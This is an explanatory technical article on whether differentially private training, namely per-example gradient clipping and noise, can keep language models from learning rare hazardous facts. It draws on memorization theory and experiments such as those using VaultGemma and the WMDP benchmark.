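# Limiting per-example influence as a defence against narrow hazardous knowledge

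## What does it mean to limit one example's influence?

Limiting per-example influence means training a machine-learning model so that no single training example can change the resulting model by more than a set amount. The techniques come from privacy research. For example, a hospital may want a model that learns from its patients' records but cannot recite any of them, and the standard approach is to limit how much each record can change the model. A model trained this way also learns facts less well if they appear only a few times in its data. That is a drawback for most users, but it may be desirable when the fact is a technical detail that matters for a weapon.

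Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous collections of web pages, papers and code. Nobody has read it all, and some of it is hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would materially help someone cause mass harm. The usual remedies begin by finding that material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, for instance, used a keyword list and a trained classifier to strip text on dual-use biology out of the training data before they trained a model on the rest. A cap on influence suggests a route with no search in it at all. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

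1. Dangerous details are rare in training data.
2. A model picks up a rare detail from the handful of examples that contain it.
3. If each example can move the model only slightly, a handful of them cannot teach it the detail.
4. The cap falls on every example alike, so nobody has to know which ones are dangerous.

Limiting each example's influence is attractive because nobody has to know which examples are hazardous. The defence can fail in several ways. The model may still learn a detail that sounds obscure because it appears in two hundred documents, or infer it from ordinary chemistry without ever having read it. The cap on influence may also be too loose to have much effect, or so tight that the model is useless.

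Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) made a similar argument in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, but with the opposite worry, that medical and legal systems would get facts wrong. They reasoned that limiting the influence of individual examples should make a model struggle with facts that appear only a few times, while it still captures the ones that recur. Their experiments complicated this prediction, because the models made false statements in place of the rare facts rather than just leaving them out.

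### Examples, gradients and steps

A language model is a very large formula that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, of which there can be billions. A training example is whatever the training method treats as one item. For language models, this is often a fixed-length run of tokens cut from a longer document or joined from several short ones, so an example often doesn't correspond to a single document or fact.

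For each example, a number called the loss measures how badly the model predicted the text. The gradient of the loss is another list of numbers, one per parameter, and it gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest. It also has a length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which the literature calls its norm), usually greater when the text surprised the model. A training step, in the standard form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, take as their starting point, draws a random batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

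$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $\eta$ for the learning rate (how far each step goes), $B$ for the number of examples in the batch and $g_i$ for the gradient of example $i$. Training repeats this update many thousands of times.

During training, an example affects the model only through its gradient $g_i$. An early example also changes later gradients by changing the parameters, but that indirect effect starts with its own gradient too. The gradient is therefore a convenient place to limit an example's influence. Abadi and colleagues rejected the alternative of training as usual and then adding random noise to the final parameters to hide each example's influence. There is generally no useful, tight account of how those parameters depend on the data, and enough noise to cover the worst case would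 destroy what the model had learned.

### Influence and memorization

Influence is a counterfactual quantity. Train a model on all the data, train another with one example left out, and see how their behaviour differs. Memorization is the special case where the behaviour in question is performance on the left-out example itself. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, wrote it for text as

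$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big]$$

where $A$ is the training procedure, $S$ a random subset of the data, and $M$ the share of tokens in $x$ that the model predicts correctly. The left-hand average covers models that had $x$ in their training data and the right-hand one covers models that did not.

Retraining once per example would be impractical, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the examples. For any given document, about 100 models had seen it and 300 had not, so the researchers could use the same 400 models to measure the influence of every document in the collection. An old press release in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models that had seen it got 65 percentage points more of its tokens right than models that had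 not. A templated news item about stock options, one of many near-copies with the company name changed, scored under 0.04 because models that had not seen that copy had learned the template from the others and could still predict it well.

Under this definition, a text that every model can recite because it appears a thousand times counts as hardly memorized. This differs from ordinary usage, but it is the right distinction here because a cap on influence limits what one example does by itself. It does much less to limit what many examples teach together, and the stock-option template illustrates on a small scale how the defence would fail.

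Measuring an example's influence means measuring its effect on the model's answers to other questions, as well as whether the model can recite it. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of work on memorization, distinguish an example's self-influence, its effect on the model's prediction of that same example, from its cross-influence, its effect on the prediction of another example. For hazardous knowledge, the concern is mostly cross-influence, because someone seeking help with a weapon would ask a question in their own words rather than ask the model to complete a page of a manual. A cap on the gradient limits both kinds of influence because it limits how much the example changes the parameters, which the model uses to produce every output.

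### What differential privacy guarantees

Measured influence is an average over training runs. Differential privacy (DP) turns it into a worst-case bound. Call two datasets neighbours if one is a copy of the other with a single unit of data added or removed. A randomized training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

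$$P[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot P[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

This means that adding or removing one unit cannot make any observation about the finished model much more or less likely. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ limits how much the probability can change, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ is a stricter guarantee. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for the bound to fail, and Abadi and colleagues recommend keeping it below one divided by the size of the dataset.

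The guarantee weakens exponentially as $\varepsilon$ grows. Suppose training without a certain sequence has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a model that can state some rare detail, by guessing it or piecing it together. If the sequence is included and $\delta$ is negligible, that chance is at most about 7.4 in a thousand with $\varepsilon = 2$ and 148 in a thousand with $\varepsilon = 5$. With $\varepsilon = 8$ the upper limit is nearly three, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed one. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practitioners' guide, classes $\varepsilon \le 1$ as strong and $\varepsilon \le 10$ as reasonable, partly because real attacks on models do much worse than the formula allows. For a single dangerous detail, calling $\varepsilon = 8$ "reasonable" relies almost entirely on that experience with attacks, not on the theorem.

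DP guarantees that the model will know the detail about as well as it would have if that one unit had been left out. No value of $\varepsilon$ guarantees that the model will be ignorant of the detail, because it may still learn it from the other data.

Two models with the same $\varepsilon$ can also behave very differently. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, trained language models further on invented author profiles and then asked them what genre each author wrote in. All the runs in a comparison had the same formal guarantee and differed only in settings such as batch size, learning rate and number of steps. At $\varepsilon = 8$, some versions of one seven-billion-parameter model gave the right genre for over 80 percent of the authors, while others gave it for very few. All of these models performed well on the general task. Each profile appeared in several paraphrases,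 so a guarantee that covered one example did not cover the author's genre.

### DP-SGD, one step at a time

The usual way to get such a guarantee for a neural network is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It changes the ordinary training step in two places. In the version that Abadi and colleagues introduced for deep learning, each step goes as follows:

1. Sample a batch at random, so that each example has the same small probability $q$ of being in it.
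2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of every example in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length $C$. A gradient shorter than $C$ stays as it is, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length $C$: $\bar g_i = g_i / \max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)$.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise, a fresh bell-curve random number with standard deviation $\sigma C$, to every entry of the sum.
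6. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters as usual.

The noise scales with $C$ because it has to hide any single example's contribution to the sum, which clipping limits to $C$.

Suppose a toy model has two parameters and is trained on a batch of four examples, with $C = 1$. Three of the examples are ordinary text, and their gradients act on the first parameter. The fourth contains something rare, to which the model assigns very low probability, and it has a large gradient on the second parameter.

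| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| 3 | (0.7, 0) | 0.7 | (0.7, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 10) | 10 | (0, 1) |
| Average | (0.525, 2.5) | | (0.525, 0.25) |

Without clipping, the fourth example dominates the update by nearly five to one. Clipping cuts its contribution tenfold and leaves the ordinary examples unchanged. If we then add noise with $\sigma = 1$ and the random draw is (0.3, −0.8), the sum goes from (2.1, 1) to (2.4, 0.2), and the average becomes (0.6, 0.05). The movement along the first parameter is about the same as before, but the movement along the second has nearly vanished. Another draw could as easily have doubled or reversed it, so nobody could tell from the 0.05 whether the fourth example was in the batch.

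The contrast grows with batch size. In a batch of 3,001, with 3,000 ordinary examples like these and one rare one, the ordinary pull adds up to about 2,100. The rare pull and the standard deviation of the noise are both still at most 1. The update therefore reflects what many examples share but not what only one contains, which is all the proposal requires.

An example's influence can accumulate over a training run because training draws it repeatedly. Over $T$ steps, training draws the example about $qT$ times, and if its gradient points the same way every time, it contributes at most $qTC$ in total. Independent noise partly cancels itself, so it accumulates only to about $\sigma C\sqrt{T}$. The ratio of signal to noise is then $q\sqrt{T}/\sigma$. Apart from constants and a term in $\delta$, this is the formula that Abadi and colleagues proved for $\varepsilon$. In one of their worked cases,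 each batch holds a hundredth of the data, $\sigma$ is 4 and training lasts 10,000 steps, so training draws each example about a hundred times. The result is $\varepsilon \approx 1.26$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

### Ordinary clipping does something else

Clipping is also common in ordinary training of large models, but there it doesn't usually cap each example's influence. Abadi and colleagues note that outside privacy work it usually suffices to clip after averaging. This limits the size of the averaged gradient, but a single example can still account for most of it.

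In the toy batch, the plain average was (0.525, 2.5), with a length of about 2.55. Clipping that average to length 1 gives roughly (0.21, 0.98). This shrinks both pulls by the same factor, so the rare example still outweighs the other three together by nearly five to one, whereas per-example clipping cut only the rare example's pull. Clipping the average keeps a single bad batch from moving the parameters too far, but it doesn't limit any example's share of the step.

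In general, with per-example clipping, adding one example to a batch changes the averaged update by at most $C/B$, or a thousandth of $C$ for a batch of a thousand. With clipping after the average, one example with a large enough gradient can reverse the update, changing it by up to $2C$ regardless of batch size.

Ordinary training does not clip each example, partly because doing so takes extra computation. Neural network software computes the gradient of a whole batch at once, and many libraries give no easy access to each example's gradient. Ponomareva and colleagues call computing these separate gradients the slowest part of DP-SGD, although better implementations have brought its speed closer to that of ordinary training.

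### Clipping without noise

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) summarises the standard view that clipping keeps any one record from dominating the update, and noise masks the contribution that remains. The noise matters even when that contribution is small. In the toy batch, clipping alone left the rare example with a pull of 0.25 along the second parameter, where no other example was pulling. Without noise, there is no finite $\varepsilon$ to report, and the pulls add up if the example appears again.

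A tighter threshold does not change this. With $C = 0.1$, all four gradients shrink to length 0.1 and their sum is (0.3, 0.1). Each example now contributes equally, whatever the original length of its gradient. The rare example no longer counts for more because it is surprising, but it still contributes one part in four, and a higher learning rate could scale that part back up to any size.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested clipping with and without noise. They gave four small language models further training (fine-tuning) on 75,000 ordinary task examples mixed with 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each of which appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They trained each model three ways: normally, with per-example clipping at $C = 1$, and with clipping plus noise at $\varepsilon = 5$. They then prompted each model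 with the text that had preceded each address or number in training and checked whether it produced the right one.

With normal training, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B revealed at least half of the secrets once these had appeared 10 times. Clipping raised that threshold to 50 repeats for the Llama model but only to 20 for the Gemma one. For Gemma-3-1B, the threshold was 50 repeats with or without clipping. The fourth model, which Google had pretrained with differential privacy, never revealed half of the secrets under any method. With noise added, Noor and colleagues recovered no secrets from any model, even at 50 repeats.

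That result is better than the theory requires, because a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 5$ for one copy becomes almost meaningless for fifty. It is good evidence that noise provides most of the protection, at least at these settings, but weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge. An email address is an arbitrary string that the model must store exactly and can't work out from other things it has learned, while a technical detail can be partly remembered, paraphrased or inferred. All three methods also ran for the same three epochs at the same low learning rate, so the noise may have worked partly by preventing learning in general. The loss in ordinary performance varied between models.

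### The unit, and why a fact is not one

A DP guarantee depends on what counts as a unit. A unit can be a sentence, a document or everything one person ever wrote, and the same $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ means something different in each case. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that, for language models, plain DP-SGD protects one row in a batch, and engineers choose the length of a row mostly for reasons other than privacy. The same $\varepsilon$ therefore protects 32 tokens in one system and 128 in another. If an example occurs several times, its repetitions "dilute" the guarantee.

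The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public case, a Google model with a guarantee for sequences of 1,024 tokens. A row here can be far from a meaningful unit of text, because the pipeline splits long documents over several sequences and packs short, unrelated ones into a single sequence. The pipeline may also sample the same document up to seven times, and repeated sequences then count as separate units.

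A harmless fact, such as the melting point of an obscure compound, may turn up in a handbook, two abstracts, a patent and a forum thread. The method caps the influence of each of these five sequences separately, without accounting for what they share. The handbook's sequence may also hold forty other melting points, all under the same cap. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, the blog post that announced the model, that if information about a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model essentially does not know the fact, but if many sequences contain it, the model will in general be able to supply it. This clearly supports the proposal's logic for facts that occur in one sequence, but shows its limit for facts that occur in many. The guarantee for a single sequence does not establish how many sequences are enough for the model to learn a fact.

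In principle, the unit could be the fact itself. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. Its illustration is a trading company that wants to train a coding assistant on its own code without letting every employee extract every team's secret strategy. The method takes a list of secrets and a record of which examples contain them, then adjusts how often it samples each example so that no secret appears too often for the protection that secret needs. Compared with plain DP-SGD on the whole dataset, the method used about an eighth of the noise and cut test loss by about 7.5 percent.

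But somebody has to supply the list. Ganesh and colleagues take it as given in their experiments and admit that drawing it up is "perhaps the most challenging part" of using their definition in practice. For hazardous knowledge, having the list would also make the cap unnecessary, because anyone who knew which examples contained each dangerous fact could filter them out. Without the list, a cap can protect sequences but not facts.

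A possible compromise uses the fact that DP can treat any group of examples as one unit. Software could group passages by subject without judging whether the subject is dangerous. It would have to recognize the same fact in different words, such as in a handbook and a forum thread. The cap would also have to apply to every subject, including medicine and engineering. Grouping makes the units larger and fewer, so the model would lose more general ability for the same $\varepsilon$.

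### How to tell whether a model has hazardous knowledge

Testing any of this requires a measure of hazardous knowledge. Researchers commonly use a proxy, because an exam on how to build weapons would be unsafe to publish. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of several thousand four-way multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from models of how an attack might proceed. They aimed for material between textbook knowledge and real instructions, which meant knowledge that is a precursor to the dangerous kind, closely related to it, or one of several components of it. Experts then removed anything they considered sensitive. Most later work relies on the biology part, WMDP-Bio, which covers six topics, including dual-use virology, the history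 of bioweapons and research on viral vectors.

Guessing gives 25 percent. Zephyr-7B, an open model of the time, scored 65.5 percent on the biology questions, and the larger Yi-34B scored 76.3. A model that scores near 25 percent probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows in the right order. A model can also sometimes pick the right option from the way the options are worded. O'Brien and colleagues prepared a subset of WMDP-Bio to guard against such shortcuts, along with a version without answer options.

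We could learn little about a cap on influence from the WMDP score alone, because a cap that makes the model worse at everything will lower that score too. A better measure is how much more the model's score drops on WMDP than on ordinary questions of similar difficulty, with both drops measured against a model trained on the same data without the cap.

Even then, WMDP may be a misleading proxy. Li and colleagues checked it against 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Their two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after a procedure meant to remove the knowledge. This supports using the public questions to test methods that suppress a whole subject. But a cap on influence affects knowledge according to how often it appears in the training data, so scores on the public and private questions could differ. Li and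 colleagues say that much of what the benchmark asks about building biological agents is easy for a low-skilled person to find online. A capped model might keep all of that knowledge and still lack the rarer details the cap is meant to exclude, with little change in its WMDP score.

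## Why do models memorise rare examples?

Image classifiers often get 95 to 100 percent of their training labels right but only 50 to 80 percent of the labels on new images. They have evidently memorised many labels that they could not have predicted from the rest of the data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that memorising is often the best a learner can do, though machine-learning courses usually teach it as a failure to find patterns that carry over to new cases. When rare cases make up a large part of the data, a learner that doesn't memorise them is less accurate than one that does.

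This theory is the main reason to expect a cap on per-example influence to work against rare knowledge. It also gives a way to calculate how much the cap would reduce the model's performance.

### The weight of a rare example

Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations. For example, photographs labelled "bird" show hundreds of species, in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. Each combination of species and setting is a subpopulation with its own frequency. A few are common and a great many are rare. The learner has a prior, which is a rough estimate of how the frequencies are distributed, but it does not have the frequency of each subpopulation. All members of a subpopulation share one correct label, and the learner often can't predict that label without training on at least one member.

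A training set of $n$ examples contains some subpopulations many times, some once and some not at all. The theorem relates a learner's error on new examples to the training labels it fails to fit:

$$\mathrm{err}(A) \ge \mathrm{opt} + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\ell} \tau_\ell \cdot \mathrm{errn}(A, \ell)\Big]$$

Here $\mathrm{err}(A)$ is the expected error rate of the learner $A$, and $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest rate that any algorithm could reach with the same amount of data. The term $\mathrm{errn}(A, \ell)$ counts the subpopulations that appear exactly $\ell$ times in the training set and whose label the trained model still gets wrong. Each of these mistakes costs $\tau_\ell$:

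$$\tau_\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[\alpha^{\ell+1}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[\alpha^{\ell}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\big]}$$

The averages are over the frequencies $\alpha$ that a subpopulation might have under the prior. Up to a constant factor, $\alpha^{\ell}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}$ is the probability that a subpopulation of frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly $\ell$ times in $n$ draws. Following Bayes' rule, the formula weights each possible frequency by that probability and takes the average. So $\tau_\ell$ is the best estimate of how common a subpopulation is, given that it appeared $\ell$ times. A model with the wrong label for that subpopulation will be wrong on all of its future members, which make up an expected share $\tau_\ell$ of new examples.

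### When is an example seen once worth fitting?

Feldman gives the example of 10,000 training examples drawn from a mixture. Half of all data comes from uncommon kinds of case, each with a frequency of one in 10,000, and half comes from freak cases, each with a frequency of one in 100 million.

| | Uncommon kinds | Freak kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 5,000 | 50 million |
| Kinds that appear exactly once in training | about 1,840 | about 5,000 |
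| Error avoided by fitting all of those | 18.4 points | 0.005 points |

About 6,840 kinds appear exactly once, and the literature calls these examples singletons. A singleton has a 27 percent chance of belonging to an uncommon kind, so $\tau_1$ is about 0.27 divided by 10,000. Nearly all the benefit of memorizing singletons comes from the 1,840 uncommon ones, but nothing in the training set distinguishes them from the rest, so the learner has to memorize all 6,840 to get the 18.4 points.

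Without the rare subpopulations, $\tau_1$ would fall to about one in 100 million and memorising singletons would be pointless. An example seen once is worth fitting when a good share of the data lies in subpopulations with a frequency near $1/n$, common enough that a training set of size $n$ should contain about one example from each.

Real data often contains a substantial share of singletons, examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation. In a Zipf distribution, a standard model of long-tailed data, the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and $n = 50{,}000$ examples, Feldman calculates that about 17 percent of the examples are singletons and that a subpopulation seen once has an expected frequency, $\tau_1$, of about $0.47/n$. In a task with ten labels, a learner that only guesses on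 the singletons adds about 7 percentage points to an unavoidable error rate of about 15 percent. The same formula gives an expected frequency of roughly $1.1/n$ for a subpopulation seen twice and $9/n$ for one seen ten times, so failing to learn a recurring subpopulation increases error much more.

New examples are rarely exact copies of old ones, so Feldman multiplies each weight by a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the model's predictions on the rest of a subpopulation follow its prediction on the training example. Feldman shows that this link is strong for some simple classifiers and argues that neural networks probably have it too. Without this link, memorising an example would bring little benefit and pose little danger, because the model could not apply it to new examples.

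### What differential privacy costs

A learner that can't memorize has to leave some singletons unfitted, and the theorem puts a price on each one. Feldman worked this out for differential privacy. Suppose that, from the rest of the data, the best possible guess at a singleton's label is right with probability $p$. An $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private learner then gets the label right with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}p + \delta$, so each singleton costs it at least

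$$\tau_1\,(1 - e^{\varepsilon}p - \delta)$$

in accuracy. This applies even to a weaker form of privacy that protects only the labels. With ten equally likely labels, a negligible $\delta$ and $\varepsilon = \ln 6$ (about 1.8), the learner can get at most 60 percent of the singletons right. For 5,000 Zipf-distributed subpopulations and 50,000 examples, Feldman puts the lowest possible error rate at 1.8 percent and the added cost of privacy at about 1.5 points. The cost is higher where data is scarcer or more varied, which is one reason why privacy costs some groups more accuracy than others.

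The defence depends on this, though Feldman presents it as a problem for privacy. The bound is strongest for details that are hard to guess from the rest of the data. With ten possible labels, it rules out nothing at $\varepsilon = 2.4$. But if a model trained on the rest of the data would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a detail, adding the example that contains it keeps that chance below 0.3 percent even at $\varepsilon = 8$, as long as $\delta$ is negligible and no other example contains the detail. If two examples contain it, the effective $\varepsilon$ doubles and the bound rules out nothing.

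Feldman's argument also applies to any other method that provably keeps memorization below some level. Clipping without noise has no such guarantee, so the theory suggests the direction of its effect but not the size.

### Useful and useless singletons look the same

In Feldman's terms, a singleton is useless if its subpopulation will hardly ever come up again. A hazardous detail may well be useless, because almost no ordinary question depends on it, so a model could lose it with no visible effect on accuracy. Ordinary training stores it anyway, because it looks just like the singletons that are worth storing. The rarity of questions about the detail offers no protection, since a person who wants it will ask for it.

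A uniform limit on influence doesn't distinguish hazardous singletons from useful ones, so it suppresses both. The useful ones might include a drug interaction from a single case report or a fix for an obscure piece of software.

With outside information about the true frequencies, a learner could identify the freak cases in the table and skip them with almost no loss of accuracy. Feldman also suggests setting looser limits on influence for subgroups that would otherwise lose the most accuracy. For hazardous knowledge, the outside information would again be a list of dangerous examples.

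Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, distinguish atypical but valid examples from noise such as wrong labels. They criticise privacy methods for discarding atypical examples that matter for fairness along with the noise, and they call for training methods that discard only the noise. Such methods would weaken the defence, because they would also keep accurate technical details, which are valid rare examples.

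### Tests on images

Feldman's argument is mathematical, and nobody knows the true subpopulations of a real dataset. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested its main prediction, that memorising particular training examples helps a model classify particular new ones correctly. They compared models that had seen an example with models that had not, a method that Zhang and colleagues later applied to text. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a smaller one with a hundred classes, with each model trained on a random 70 percent of the images.

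In ImageNet, about 32 percent of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3, meaning that training on the image raised the model's chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Many of these images were odd but correctly labelled, and others were ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing all the memorized images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, partly because the random set also contained memorized images.

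Feldman and Zhang found better evidence in individual pairs of images, where one memorized training image raised accuracy on one test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving nearly 9 percent of the test images, and most of those test images depended on a single training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, at most about 2 percent of the data, overall accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 percent. Almost the entire loss came from the test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72 to 45 percent. In ImageNet they found 1,641 pairs, involving about 3 percent of the test images.

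Some of this has little to do with rare knowledge, because the most strongly linked pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80 percent of the pairs were more weakly linked, and most of those showed similar scenes from different sources, as the theory predicts.

Feldman and Zhang also found that memorization happens mostly in the layers before the last. When they took a network already trained on all the images and retrained only its last layer, 38 training images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network. If language models behave similarly, a cap on each example's influence would have to apply throughout training, because limiting only the last layer would leave most of the memorization in place.

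### Tests on text

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on three language tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. They used a small pretrained language model and estimated memorization with a mathematical approximation instead of retraining. The most memorized examples were again atypical. In the most memorized tenth of negative reviews, 36 percent of phrases were positive, compared with 23 percent across all negative reviews. Removing the most memorized 30 percent of reviews lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 points for a random 30 percent.

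One of their examples resembles a rare fact. The model had to connect "piano" with "keyboard" to infer that "a man is playing the piano" follows from a sentence about a man playing a keyboard, and the two words appeared as a pair only twice in the training data. This example was among the most memorized of its kind. However, the tasks have between two and ten possible answers, and the model had already learned English from other text, so these results provide little evidence about how a model first learns a technical detail.

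Zhang and colleagues trained 1,200 models to measure memorization in web pages, news and Wikipedia. These models are closer to large language models, since they learned to predict text from scratch. All three collections contained rare, strongly memorized documents. The documents with the highest scores mostly had unusual formats, such as tables, text in capitals or mixed languages, while news reports of specific events scored somewhat lower. Memorization increased throughout training, which lasted 60 passes over the data. Large language models are usually trained for far fewer passes, so these scores may be higher than theirs would be.

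Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a training document helped a model predict another, unseen document. The largest effects, up to about 38 percentage points of accuracy, came from near-identical copies. An article about an ice hockey match raised accuracy on another site's reworded version by about 7 points, and a report of a food recall raised accuracy on another report of the same recall by under 4 points. Documents with very high memorization scores affected other texts less than those with middling scores, possibly because many were badly formatted. A high memorization score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can use what a document contains.

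### How much of an example must a model store?

Feldman's theorem is about memorising labels, and a label may take only a few bits to store. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proves that an accurate learner sometimes has to store nearly the whole example.

One of their tasks is a simplified version of predicting the next word. Each subpopulation has a hidden string of $d$ random bits. A training example gives the name of the subpopulation and the beginning of its string, up to a random point. The test gives a beginning of some other length and asks for the next bit. With only one example to go on, the learner can't know which position the test will ask about, so it has to keep almost everything it saw. In the version without errors in the strings, if the learner's accuracy is within $s$ of the best possible,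 it must store at least

$$\frac{d+1}{2}\,\big(1 - h(2s)\big)$$

bits. The first factor is the average length of an example. The function $h$ measures uncertainty and goes to zero as $s$ does, so a learner close to the best accuracy has to store the example practically in full.

In another task, each item has $d$ features. A few define its category and the rest are random. After seeing only one item from a category, the learner can't distinguish the defining features from the random ones, so it has to store a large part of both, even though most of what it stores is irrelevant. Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on artificial data of this kind, then queried them to reconstruct the items that were the only examples of their category. On average they recovered over 97 percent of the bits.

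They also showed that differential privacy rules this out, because it limits how much information a model can hold about each example, however long the example is. At $\varepsilon = 8$ with a negligible $\delta$, their formula allows roughly 20 bits per example, while a page of text contains thousands. Even if $\varepsilon$ grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is far too loose to count as private, a learner can't come close to the best accuracy on these tasks. This is encouraging for the defence, since a guarantee too loose for privacy could still keep a model from storing whole passages. However, a short detail takes far fewer bits to store. One value out of a thousand equally likely ones takes only ten. The limit also assumes that examples are independent, but web documents often contain text copied from one another.

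### What changes when examples multiply

Brown and colleagues' proofs are for subpopulations with a single example. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, worked out what happens in subpopulations with more than one. They measured excess memorization, which is the information a model holds about its training examples beyond what it holds about the subpopulation they came from.

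When examples scatter around a common centre, an accurate learner with $m$ of them has to store about $d/m$ bits of excess information, so ten examples require about a tenth as much as one. In the task with a few defining features, the requirement is about $d/2^{2m}$, so each extra example divides it by four. In that task the learner can compare its examples and discard any feature that varies between them. Feldman and colleagues found simple algorithms that nearly achieve these minimums, at least when $m$ is not too large.

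They argue that this applies to language models but do not test it experimentally. Predicting the next token is a kind of classification, and language models represent similar contexts as nearby points, so a rare subject resembles a cluster with few examples.

Models learn a subject better as more is written about it, even if their excess memorization of each example falls, because that measure leaves out whatever the examples have in common. If twenty reports describe one procedure, the model can lose the wording of all twenty and still retain the procedure. The stock-option template, which had a low memorization score, was one example. Zhang and colleagues found that, among about 38,000 news articles with at least one near-copy in the collection, those with more near-copies tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.39). A developer who relied on such scores to judge whether a cap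 was working could therefore see low memorization in a model that had learned the hazardous material well.

### Facts and inferences outside the theory

The argument that learners must memorise is about labels of examples seen roughly once. A fact that five documents state in different words, like the melting point described earlier, could count as five singletons or as one subpopulation seen five times. According to Feldman, subpopulations depend on how the learning algorithm represents its data and need not match human categories. A small model might represent a handbook entry and a forum post as unrelated, while a more capable one might represent them as the same thing, so that the fact is no longer rare. In the small models that Zhang and colleagues studied, one document mostly helped with another when the two shared wording, but they expected larger models to show the effect between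 texts that share only their meaning.

A bigger gap is that the theory does not account for reasoning. The bound on private learners depends on $p$, the chance of getting a singleton right from the rest of the data, which the theory takes as given. Brown and colleagues assume that subpopulations are independent, so that examples of one reveal nothing about another, and they call this a significant simplification for natural language. The assumption fits chemistry and biology poorly, because textbooks teach principles that apply to cases none of them mention. If a model can work out a dangerous detail from those principles, $p$ may be close to one before the model reads any document that contains the detail. Capping that document's influence would then make almost no difference.

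## Do models trained with these limits fail to learn rare facts?

Models trained with these limits mostly fail to learn rare facts, but in several experiments they also fail to learn much else. In theory, a cap on influence removes rare facts first. Confirming this requires showing that rare facts disappear while common facts and general ability survive, and few experiments measure all three in one model. Fine-tuning experiments give clearer evidence than pretraining ones because researchers can plant a fact and count its copies. The evidence for pretraining, where a language model learns most of what it knows, comes mainly from VaultGemma.

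### Planted facts

Ramesh and colleagues made up 30 facts about imaginary places, such as the name of a capital or a currency. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these sentences for 15 epochs (passes over the data). Each fact appeared 1 to 60 times per epoch, or 15 to 900 times in all. They kept the clipping threshold fixed and raised the noise in steps, lowering ε from infinity to about 6. They counted a group of five facts as learned if the model gave the right answers an average probability of at least one half.

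Without noise, the pretrained GPT-2 learned even the facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30 it learned only those that appeared 60 times per epoch. At ε = 13 and below it learned none.

For ε = 1,311, Ramesh and colleagues give the threshold as 30 repeats per epoch in one sentence and 7 in a later one. There they contrast it with a GPT-2 that started from random parameters and needed 30. Seven is probably right, because they call the gap between the two models stark, and there would be no gap if both needed 30.

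The noise was so small that the formal guarantee, ε = 1,311, was worthless, but it still kept the model from reliably recalling facts that appeared 45 times in training. This is encouraging for the defence, because the protection in practice was much stronger than the theorem guarantees.

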